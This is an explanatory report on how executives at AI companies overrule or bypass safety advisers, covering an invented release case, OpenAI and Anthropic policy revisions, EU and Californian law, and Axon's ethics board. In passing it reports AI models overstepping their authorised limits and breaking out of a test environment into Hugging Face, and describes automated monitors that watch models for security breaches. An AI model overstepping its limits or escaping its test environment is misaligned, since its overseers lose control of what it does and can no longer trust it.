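# Leaders overruling expert advisers on AI risk assessments

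## What does it mean to overrule an expert adviser on AI risk?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build AI models, the trained programs behind products like ChatGPT and Claude. Before releasing a new model, they try to estimate how much damage it could do, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The people inside a company who study these dangers usually advise an executive, who decides what to do. Strictly speaking, overruling an adviser means receiving their recommendation and then deciding against it.

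An adviser here is any person or body that assesses a risk and recommends what to do but doesn't make the decision. Advisers include the safety team (the employees who test models for dangerous abilities and design safeguards) and advisory bodies (standing groups of insiders or outsiders that a company appoints to give recommendations). The decision-maker is the executive, committee or board with the right to decide whether the company trains, uses or releases a model. A decision-maker who hears the adviser's objections and goes ahead anyway overrules the adviser. One who never asks, or who decides before the adviser can answer, bypasses the adviser, even if the model would be released on the same day either way.

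### An invented release decision

An example shows who does what. Its outline comes from the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy for models that could cause severe harm, but the company, model and numbers in the example are invented.

A company called Tarn wants to release its model Tarn 5 on 1 June. Tarn has a written policy that sets a capability threshold in biology. A model crosses the threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The policy then requires stronger safeguards, and Tarn may not release the model until they have made the risk small enough.

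In April the safety team tests Tarn 5. One test is a multiple-choice exam on laboratory work with pathogens. The team agreed beforehand that a score of 70 per cent would be cause for concern, and Tarn 5 scores 81. The team includes this result in a report on the model's capabilities. A second report covers the safeguards, chiefly a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Hired attackers got past the filter in 6 of 150 attempts. The second report ends with an estimate of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Together the two reports make up the risk assessment, a reasoned judgement of how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

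Both reports go to Tarn's safety advisory group, seven senior employees whom the chief executive appointed. The group questions the testers and concludes that Tarn 5 has probably crossed the threshold and that the filter is too weak. It could ask for more evidence, but it recommends a six-week delay so that engineers can strengthen the filter and the safety team can retest it.

The chief executive reads the recommendation and hears from her head of product that a competitor will launch in May. She releases Tarn 5 on 1 June, thereby accepting the residual risk on the company's behalf. A board committee reviews the file afterwards. The board can reverse her decision, but by then customers will have been using the model for some weeks.

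### Why the assessment is a judgement

Nobody has an instrument that measures how dangerous Tarn 5 is, so a chief executive who disagrees with the advisory group about the danger is not necessarily mistaken.

Testers rely on proxies. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives an example. Researchers cannot observe whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. Tarn 5's 81 per cent is an exam score, and the exam does not cover the materials or manual skill needed to build a weapon. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that passing does not necessarily make a model dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance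 Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, includes the same caveat.

A company can find itself unable to show either that a risk is low or that it is high. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, it wrote that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the test results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, in part because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

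A score also depends on how hard the testers try. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites evidence from two organizations that evaluate AI models. Apollo Research observed that models that fail a task without tools often succeed when they are better equipped and prompted. METR found that, on certain multi-step tasks, such differences in method mattered much more than the difference between one model version and the next. For this reason OpenAI regards any one-off test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends the usual remedy, which is to keep a conservative margin. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers often omit this margin, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one.

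A lower bound on a model's ability is still not a lower bound on the harm it will do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that narrow tests, or test questions that leaked into the training data, can make a model look more useful in practice than it is. An assessor who knows that a model can do a task also knows little about when it will try or how reliably it will succeed. The risk depends on the users too. Releasing Tarn 5 to forty vetted hospitals carries a different risk from releasing it to anyone with an email address. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that understanding a system's risk requires looking at real deployments, and cites a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real use. Tarn's advisers have to reach a judgement before there is any real use to study. Even the filter's 4 per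 cent failure rate comes from hired attackers who worked for a few weeks, and a determined group might spend a year.

So the advisers weigh the evidence. OpenAI says it uses "holistic judgment", informed by test results, to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. But *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) observes that these uncertain results feed into decisions that require a clear-cut choice. Whether to release Tarn 5 on 1 June is one such decision.

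### Five things that go by the name of overruling

People ordinarily use "overruled" for at least five different events, any of which could result in Tarn 5 reaching customers on 1 June. The events differ in what the chief executive knew when she decided and in what an outsider could find out later.

In the example so far, the group recommended a delay and the chief executive plainly rejected it. This leaves a clear record inside the company, because the written decision contradicts the written recommendation. Outsiders may see little of that record. OpenAI, for example, promises to document its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees ask for a summary. It promises the public the scope of the tests, the results and its own reasons for a major release, with redactions where necessary, but not the group's recommendation. A reader of the launch documents would learn why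 the company went ahead, but not whether anyone had advised against it.

If the chief executive releases Tarn 5 while the advisory group is still waiting for the second report, she has bypassed the group. A product manager could bypass it less visibly by filing Tarn 5 as a minor update to Tarn 4, so that nobody starts the procedure. Bypassing leaves a gap in the file, such as a missing recommendation or one dated after the release. Outsiders can spot a gap only if they know what should be there, and disclosure laws help with this. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to share how they govern and reduce risk, and that the EU's AI Act imposes similar documentation duties. Once a company has promised a report with every major model, outsiders can easily notice when one is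 missing.

A chief executive can also undermine an assessment by following every step but allowing too little time. Say the testers need six weeks and she gives them nine days. They find nothing alarming, the advisory group recommends release, and she agrees. Nobody has rejected advice or skipped a step, but test scores tend to rise with the testers' effort, so a rushed assessment errs toward finding the model safe. Evidence of rushing includes when the testers received the final version, when the company released it, and which tests they ran. Departing staff can also provide evidence, though it is less exact. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow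 down. A complaint about the general pace does not establish that the testers of any particular model ran out of time.

Rewriting the assessment is probably the hardest of the five to detect. The safety team's draft reads "we cannot rule out that Tarn 5 would help a novice". A vice-president changes this to "we found no evidence that Tarn 5 would help a novice" before the advisory group sees it. Both sentences can be true of the same results. The group reads the second one and recommends release, and the official record shows everyone in agreement. Managers routinely edit drafts, and correcting a mistake improves them. An edit bypasses the adviser when it changes the conclusion and the people who did the work don't accept the change. The evidence is in old drafts and the drafters' memories, which outsiders can rarely get at without a leak or a lawsuit. An independent organisation with access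 to the company's models or records can learn more by rerunning the tests. It also helps if companies publish results from before and after safeguards are added, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* proposes, because readers can then tell whether a reassuring conclusion depends on the model's limited abilities or on its safeguards. Anthropic has promised that expert reviewers will, in certain circumstances, see its risk reports with few or no redactions, but a reviewer who saw only the finished report would still miss the vice-president's edit.

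Or the chief executive could have avoided the whole argument by changing the rule the previous autumn. In November Tarn redraws its biology threshold so that it covers only models that help experts create new pathogens. Tarn 5 falls short of that, and in May the advisory group has no grounds for asking for a delay. This leaves the most public trace, because companies publish their policies and number the versions. In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off the list of dangers that its framework covers, explained that such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and recorded the change in a log. Critics responded quickly. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that the downgrade struck him as a mistake. (Harmful manipulation has since become a risk category in the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for which OpenAI undertakes to publish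 material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.)

An outsider cannot tell from a change log whether the advisers objected. If they proposed the new rule themselves, they weren't overruled, and a company that discovers it set a threshold badly has good reason to change it. Timing is a clue, so a threshold changed while the company is training a model that would have crossed the old one deserves more scrutiny than one changed a year earlier.

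### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

In the case of the plain rejection, the chief executive may have refused for different reasons. Perhaps the advisory group put the chance that Tarn 5 would contribute to a mass-casualty attack within a year at 1 in 1,000, and she thought it nearer 1 in 100,000 because she doubted that exam answers carry over to the laboratory. That is a disagreement about a fact, and a trial with real novices could change either side's mind, at least in principle. Or perhaps she accepted 1 in 1,000 and thought the risk worth running for the medical research that Tarn 5 would speed up, while her advisers thought that no company should run it. A trial can't settle that disagreement, because it is about how much risk is acceptable, and for what.

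Established risk management separates estimating a risk from deciding whether it is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues explain that analysts first estimate likelihood and severity, and then someone compares the estimate with a criterion fixed in advance. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The regulator sets the aviation figure, so an airliner's manufacturer and its engineers can disagree only about the facts.

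Tarn has no figure of this kind. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which describe what a model can do but not how probable the harm is or how much of it anyone should tolerate. Governments made shared risk thresholds a goal at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that nobody had published a generally accepted set. People therefore make the value judgment when they interpret words like "sufficiently", as when OpenAI asks its advisory group whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

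When Tarn's advisory group recommends a delay, it combines an estimate of the risk with an opinion about how much risk is acceptable. Its members' expertise supports the estimate far better than the opinion. A chief executive who accepts the estimate but rejects the opinion has overruled the recommendation without contradicting the experts in their area of expertise. If she substitutes her own estimate, she does contradict them there, and she should give them evidence for it. The experts' limited authority over how much risk is acceptable doesn't mean the decision is hers, since the people a mistake would harm mostly work elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to involve the public in such judgements.

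Some disputes that look factual are about who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the tests on Tarn 5 come back ambiguous. The advisers object that nobody has shown the model to be safe, the chief executive answers that nobody has shown it to be dangerous, and both are right about the evidence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reads Righetti's argument about tests as assuming that policymakers must prove a model dangerous. Miotti and Wasil instead want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, as is common in other high-risk sectors. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that it was, which is a decision about the burden of proof made without further testing.

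Real cases involve both kinds of question. In September 2026 OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from giving up on difficult tasks. Testers can count how often a model oversteps, but someone must still choose how much overstepping to accept in exchange for persistence. Jain's public remarks don't establish whether anyone at OpenAI argued for release, or whether any such argument was about how often the model overstepped or how much overstepping was acceptable.

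## Who has the final say inside the leading AI companies?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate decides whether to release a model, and the board can reverse that decision. Other large developers have broadly similar formal arrangements, in which safety staff assess the model and someone more senior decides. No company clearly promises to tell the public when a decision goes against a recommendation.

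The table compares six companies' policies. For OpenAI, it combines the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) with the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). The other policies are the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025), xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025). Companies revise these policies often, so later editions may differ from the table.

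| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Written reasons | Is an overruling published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Board | Yes, a justification for accepting the risk | Not promised; OpenAI publishes its own reasons for major releases |
| Anthropic | Staff who prepare risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No separate procedure | Yes, in risk reports | Not promised; Anthropic publishes redacted risk reports |
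| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | Not stated | Yes, for models that reach a threshold | Not promised |
| Meta | Internal and outside researchers | Senior decision-makers | Not stated | Not stated | Not promised |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not promised |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | Not stated | Yes, a written case for release | Not promised |

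A board can normally overrule or dismiss a company's executives regardless of the safety policy, so someone could still step in where the final say is listed as "Not stated". How likely a board is to do so depends on who controls it. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so its directors seem very unlikely to reverse a decision he made himself.

The companies also differ in how far they separate advice from decision. At Google DeepMind, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe. If the model has reached a threshold, a governance body must find the argument adequate before the company makes the model generally available. The same people therefore judge the evidence and give permission, and nobody within the procedure can reject their advice. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer,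 the executive who oversees the policy. If both must agree, the officer has a veto, which OpenAI's advisory group lacks. But Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is one of Anthropic's founders rather than an outsider.

Microsoft asks its assessors to argue, among other things, that a model's benefits outweigh the risk that remains, which is partly a question of values. (Microsoft also shared a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, which became the subject of a separate dispute about whether Microsoft had waited for its approval.)

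### How OpenAI's rules changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave the final decision to the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designated person, but the board could reverse it or order a different course. A Preparedness team tested models and wrote a monthly report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company, judged each case, and its chair sent it to leadership with proposed next steps and reasons.

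A sentence in brackets added that leadership could decide without the group, which had no ability to "filibuster". OpenAI had a reason for this provision, since an adviser who could delay a decision forever by not answering would have a veto in practice. But OpenAI could have addressed this with a narrower rule that gave the group a deadline and let leadership proceed once it had passed. Instead, the rules have allowed leadership from the start to decide without consulting the group at all.

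In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI says near the beginning that leadership can "approve or reject" the group's recommendations and that a board committee oversees these decisions. The board can still reverse them, but someone who read only that passage could miss this, because the power is described in an appendix, in almost the same words as in 2023. The appendix also includes the sentence about filibustering.

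The bigger change is that OpenAI no longer promises to tell the board about every recommendation. Under the 2023 draft, the monthly report went to the directors as well as to leadership. The advisory group's chair also had to share each case with the board when sending it to leadership, and OpenAI promised to give the directors appropriate documents without being asked. Under the 2025 rules, the board's committee has "visibility into processes" and may review decisions and require reports. OpenAI may still send the committee every recommendation, but if it doesn't, the directors may not know that anyone objected to a decision and would then be unlikely to reverse it.

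Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and members serve one-year terms that leadership may renew. In 2023 OpenAI said it would consult the board about these appointments, but the 2025 text does not include that promise. Leadership could decline to renew a member who recommended an unwelcome delay, though there is no public evidence that OpenAI has removed anyone for this reason. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a recommendation to release could reach the chief executive even if most members had doubts.

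OpenAI also loosened its test for release. In 2023 it scored each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place could be released. The 2025 framework instead requires that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI said that it had never really used the two lowest levels, and that rerunning the capability tests on a model with safeguards was a poor way to find out whether the safeguards worked. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible but objected that OpenAI generally didn't say how sure it had to be that safeguards would work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

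This objection is fair, but the old score also left room for discretion, because somebody had to decide that a model was "high" rather than "medium". In OpenAI's 2023 example, the advisory group's chair accepts the evidence for a high score and leadership then agrees. A chief executive who wanted to release the model could have disputed the score. The old rule did prevent leaders from agreeing that the remaining risk was high and releasing the model anyway. Under the 2025 wording, a chief executive can accept every finding in the reports and still conclude that the safeguards are sufficient.

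OpenAI's board acts through its Safety and Security Committee, which the company announced in May 2024. Four months later, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, with authority to delay a release (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). OpenAI (2025) described it as overseeing major releases. The authority to delay a release is probably more useful than the board's power to reverse one, which it may use only after customers have the model. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained program), it can't withdraw them.

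The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 added a commitment by OpenAI to record in writing why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. Recommendations from the advisory group and outside experts inform this justification "as available and appropriate". The commitment covers smaller disasters than the older *Preparedness Framework* does, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

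A written justification makes it harder for executives to claim later that they had a different reason. It could also be useful before any accident. If a company accepts a risk because only vetted hospitals will use the model, and later opens the model to everyone, anyone who reads the justification can see that the reason no longer applies. But OpenAI doesn't say that the justification must answer or even mention the advisory group's objections. A chief executive could overrule the group and write two pages about the strength of the filter without explaining why the group was wrong.

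### Which version is in force?

In its May governance framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Three months later, it announced that this foundation would change.

Two events had prompted the announcement. During a test, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. There was also preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI put it more mildly in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), writing that it "will evolve" the framework, and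 gave neither a date nor a draft.

The April 2025 version still appears to govern who decides. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, declared that Astra met the Critical threshold under the existing framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before any advanced training run continues, and said that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes determinations that staff may review with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the board's committee. None of these posts states a new rule for who decides.

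The existing framework contained an unusually firm rule about models like Astra. Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update.

OpenAI did slow down, pausing one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and putting its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, but OpenAI said in August that some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements, so work on Astra did not stop altogether. Whether this was consistent with the rule depends partly on dates, since in August OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra was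 at the Critical level. It also depends on whether setting out a standard in blog posts counts as having "specified" the safeguards, and the 2025 text doesn't say where OpenAI must specify them. Even so, it was a bad time for OpenAI to decide how strict the requirements for a Critical model should be, because it already had one to finish.

The August announcement also gave some staff a new power to stop work. Automated monitors now watch OpenAI's more capable models during training and testing that involves tools. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. People well below the chief executive therefore act first. OpenAI hasn't said who may restart the work, or whether an executive can tell the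 teams not to pause.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used to run the models it watches, so a firm that agrees to use it has some stake in the result. But monitoring helps only if someone decides to switch it on. Constantin reports that it wasn't running on the model that escaped during the Hugging Face incident. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. As a result, no alarm reached anyone who could have stopped the model.

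### Changing a rule before it applies

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise that might later have forced it to stop training. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised that if its models became too capable for its safeguards, it would stop training stronger ones until the safeguards caught up. Under the new third version, it would delay development only if it believed that it had a significant lead over its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

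Anthropic argued that a careful developer who stops alone may make the world less safe, because less careful developers would carry on and set the pace. It said the careful developer would also lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act, that a single company could not put some of the strongest safeguards in place without help, and that the test results described earlier were ambiguous. It presented the change as a general revision of the policy and did not tie it to any particular model.

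The argument about competitors is serious. If four companies are about to build the same dangerous model, one of them stopping may delay its arrival by only a few weeks. But Anthropic already had competitors when it first made the promise in 2023, and a company without competitors hardly needs to promise to pause. The promise was useful because it would hold even when stopping was expensive.

The revision also changed whose judgement counts. Under the old policy, the main questions were whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the required safeguards existed, and safety staff are well placed to answer both. Now someone must also judge how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic is, and safety testers have no special knowledge of that. An executive could accept everything the testers say about the danger and still decline to pause because a competitor is close behind, which strictly speaking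 wouldn't be overruling anyone.

If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve.

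Tarn, the invented company from the previous section, illustrates the reasoning. Its filter on dangerous biology requests fails 4 per cent of the time. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model with a filter that fails 30 per cent of the time. Anyone Tarn refuses can now try the rival, so Tarn's filter prevents less harm than before but still blocks some legitimate questions from biologists. Under a rule like OpenAI's, Tarn might loosen its filter to a 15 per cent failure rate, which would still be stricter than its rival's.

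This reasoning is weaker if attackers can use both models. Someone who gets half of a procedure from the rival and the other half from Tarn benefits from Tarn's looser filter. The rival might also fix its filter next month, and Tarn would then have the weaker safeguards until it tightened its filter again. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should cover such cases, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition holds.

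A competitor's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any public announcement. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The group could therefore recommend a release partly because a rival's model is already available, even if no one has formally lowered a requirement. OpenAI's published reasons for the release might reveal this, but the company is specifically required to acknowledge a change only when it adjusts the required safeguards.

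At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides in the usual way. The executives whom the rules are meant to restrain therefore also decide whether to keep them, though the board can reverse their decisions. For the newer governance framework, OpenAI's legal department oversees the process, and the company presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring the committee's approval. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its safety rules after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that can elect some of the directors. Anthropic's executives therefore can't drop a safety rule on their own authority, but the need for board approval didn't stop the company from dropping its promise to pause.

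### Where OpenAI's safety staff sit

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI moved its safety work back into its research organisation in July 2026, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left at the same time. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of the month. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them.

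"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told the Next Web, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web, which had based its article on that report, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

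Both accounts say that senior staff are taking responsibility for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and the Next Web says that this arrangement is not in dispute. The accounts differ over whether a team still exists when its work is divided in this way. Dylan Scandinaro, the head of Preparedness, had joined from Anthropic in February and had led Preparedness for about five months. The Next Web reported that he was staying at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

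The Next Web first wrote that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI's reply partly answers this, because Jain can see all the subjects together. But she has other duties, and a full-time team with one leader may be more likely to notice, for instance, that the biology and cybersecurity testers have the same problem with a rushed schedule. A team may also find it easier to put an objection in writing than would one specialist working among the engineers who built the model. Jan Leike, who led an earlier OpenAI safety team until he resigned in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products".

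There is also a reasonable case for the new arrangement. Specialists who work beside the engineers can find a problem while it is still easy to fix, and warnings can pile up unread in a separate department. OpenAI described the change as streamlining. The company slowed work on Astra in August, after the reorganisation, so someone there could still get a model held back. It isn't known who made that decision or whether anyone opposed it.

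The reorganisation doesn't seem to have broken any of OpenAI's rules. In 2023 OpenAI assigned the tests and the monthly report to the Preparedness team by name. The 2025 framework requires reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards but doesn't say which team must write them, so OpenAI could divide the team's work without changing its policy. But the governance framework of May 2026 lists a "Head of Preparedness" among the people who may propose amendments. If nobody has replaced Scandinaro, one of the few safety officials with that right is missing.

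### What the law requires

Neither European nor Californian law requires an AI company to follow its safety advisers' recommendations. Both require the company to describe how it makes decisions and make it risky to depart from the process it describes.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can show that they have met these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under that chapter, a company must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and may go ahead with a model only if it finds that the risks meet them. It must then send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this finding, describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and explains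 how the company made the decision, including whether outsiders had any input.

European officials may therefore learn much more about a disputed release than the public does. But a company can describe its decision truthfully without mentioning every objection. "The chief executive decided after considering the advisory group's recommendation" would be true whether or not she followed it, so officials might have to ask what the group recommended.

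The code also requires someone to oversee these risks at the level of the board or a similar body. OpenAI has given this role to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. OpenAI names a different company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, as responsible for complying with California's law. The Irish subsidiary's directors have oversight "for EU purposes", but OpenAI doesn't say whether they could hold back a release that the chief executive in San Francisco had approved.

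California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Among other things, the framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and what internal governance ensures that these reviews happen. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The fine is small for companies of this size, but a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could do more damage.

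Each company writes the framework that the law requires it to follow, so a company that promises more takes on more legal obligations. If a developer promises that its safety board will review every major model before release, and the chief executive skips a review, she has probably broken the law. At OpenAI, the chief executive could skip the Safety Advisory Group and point to the sentence that allows leadership to decide without it. The legal standing of that sentence is uncertain. OpenAI treats the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California law, which refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for "additional detail" about who decides. It is unclear whether a court would consider that detail binding on OpenAI. A company that wants to limit its legal exposure has a reason to promise less, and the law does little to discourage this.

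The law makes it harder for a company to change its framework quietly, because the company must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. But a company could still weaken a threshold on 1 June, release a model on 3 June that would have crossed the old one, and explain the change on 30 June.

California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI later announced agreements giving four outside organisations access to its models and internal systems. Bonta's remarks, as ITPro reports them, concern the company's culture and its control over its models, so it isn't clear whether the case will test the duty to follow a published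 framework. If it does, the court may have to examine what OpenAI's advisers recommended and what its leaders did next.

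## When have company leaders bypassed their advisory bodies?

Company leaders bypassed or overruled an advisory body in at least three cases that outsiders can reconstruct in some detail. In 2022 the chief executive of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, did not consult the company's ethics board before announcing a plan to put armed drones in schools. The same year, Microsoft tested OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 model on people in India before the two companies' joint safety board had reviewed it. By January 2026 OpenAI had told its well-being advisers that it would allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT despite their objections.

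The evidence is strongest for Axon, because nine of its advisers signed a public account of what happened. Most public information about the other two cases comes from court testimony, journalists' unnamed sources and the companies' replies.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces. Its AI Ethics Board had twelve members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, and could only advise. According to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board, said its operating principles required Axon to consult it before announcing the drone plan. For several years the arrangement worked reasonably well. Axon kept facial recognition off its body cameras after the board raised concerns, and withdrew a software tool that collected data from social media.

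Axon's AI ethics board spent more than a year on a proposal for a drone that carries a Taser. Police would have used it only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. In spring 2022 the members voted 8 to 4 against even a small pilot study, as nine of them later recounted in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They knew Axon might run the pilot anyway, so they also told the company what controls the pilot would need and started work on a public report.

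On 24 May a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, announced that the company had begun developing Taser drones. Under the expanded plan, Axon would station the drones in schools and other public places, and an AI surveillance system would activate them. The company had given the board two days' notice, according to *Ethics Shock*, a flyingpenguin blog post that draws on reporting by the news site Protocol. Friedman said he begged Smith to consult the board first. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned on 6 June.

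Smith overruled the board by going ahead with armed drones after a majority had advised against a far more limited pilot. He also bypassed it, because the board had never examined the use he announced. The members who resigned objected to the surveillance and thought the drones had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings. They also wrote that they had joined knowing Axon could reject their advice, and had seen it do so. This time, they wrote, the company had broken its commitment to consult them. Nine members resigned, but only eight had voted against the pilot, so if the whole board voted, at least one member who was willing to test a police drone resigned over the announcement.

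Smith argued that the drones could save lives. In a press release quoted by Fortune (2022), he said that the only workable response to a mass shooter at present was another person with a gun. *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, an Associated Press report carried by Fronteras Desk, says he also thought the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety and denied exploiting the shootings. An early announcement gives people a chance to object before a company has built anything. But Axon had no drone ready to sell, so it would have lost little by consulting for a few weeks, except the attention that the news attracted so soon after Uvalde.

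Axon paused the Taser drone project as the board members resigned. In September 2022 it set up a new council to advise on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice-president leads it. The Markup found that the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website and that the new council's operating principles weren't posted there. A charitable foundation asked shareholders to vote against the drones. Axon replied that a drone could probably have replaced lethal force in 57 per cent of fatal police shootings, but it didn't explain this analysis when The Markup asked. In July 2023 the company bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. That September it said it was still exploring the Taser drone and had nothing to sell yet.

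### The Deployment Safety Board

The dispute at Microsoft and OpenAI involves two boards. OpenAI's directors oversee its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Deployment Safety Board was a joint committee of the two companies that reviewed new models. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the companies had set up the joint board's procedures in 2021. They had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one was supposed to be reviewed before its first release or its use in another product. This process works only if the company that wants to use the model submits it to the board.

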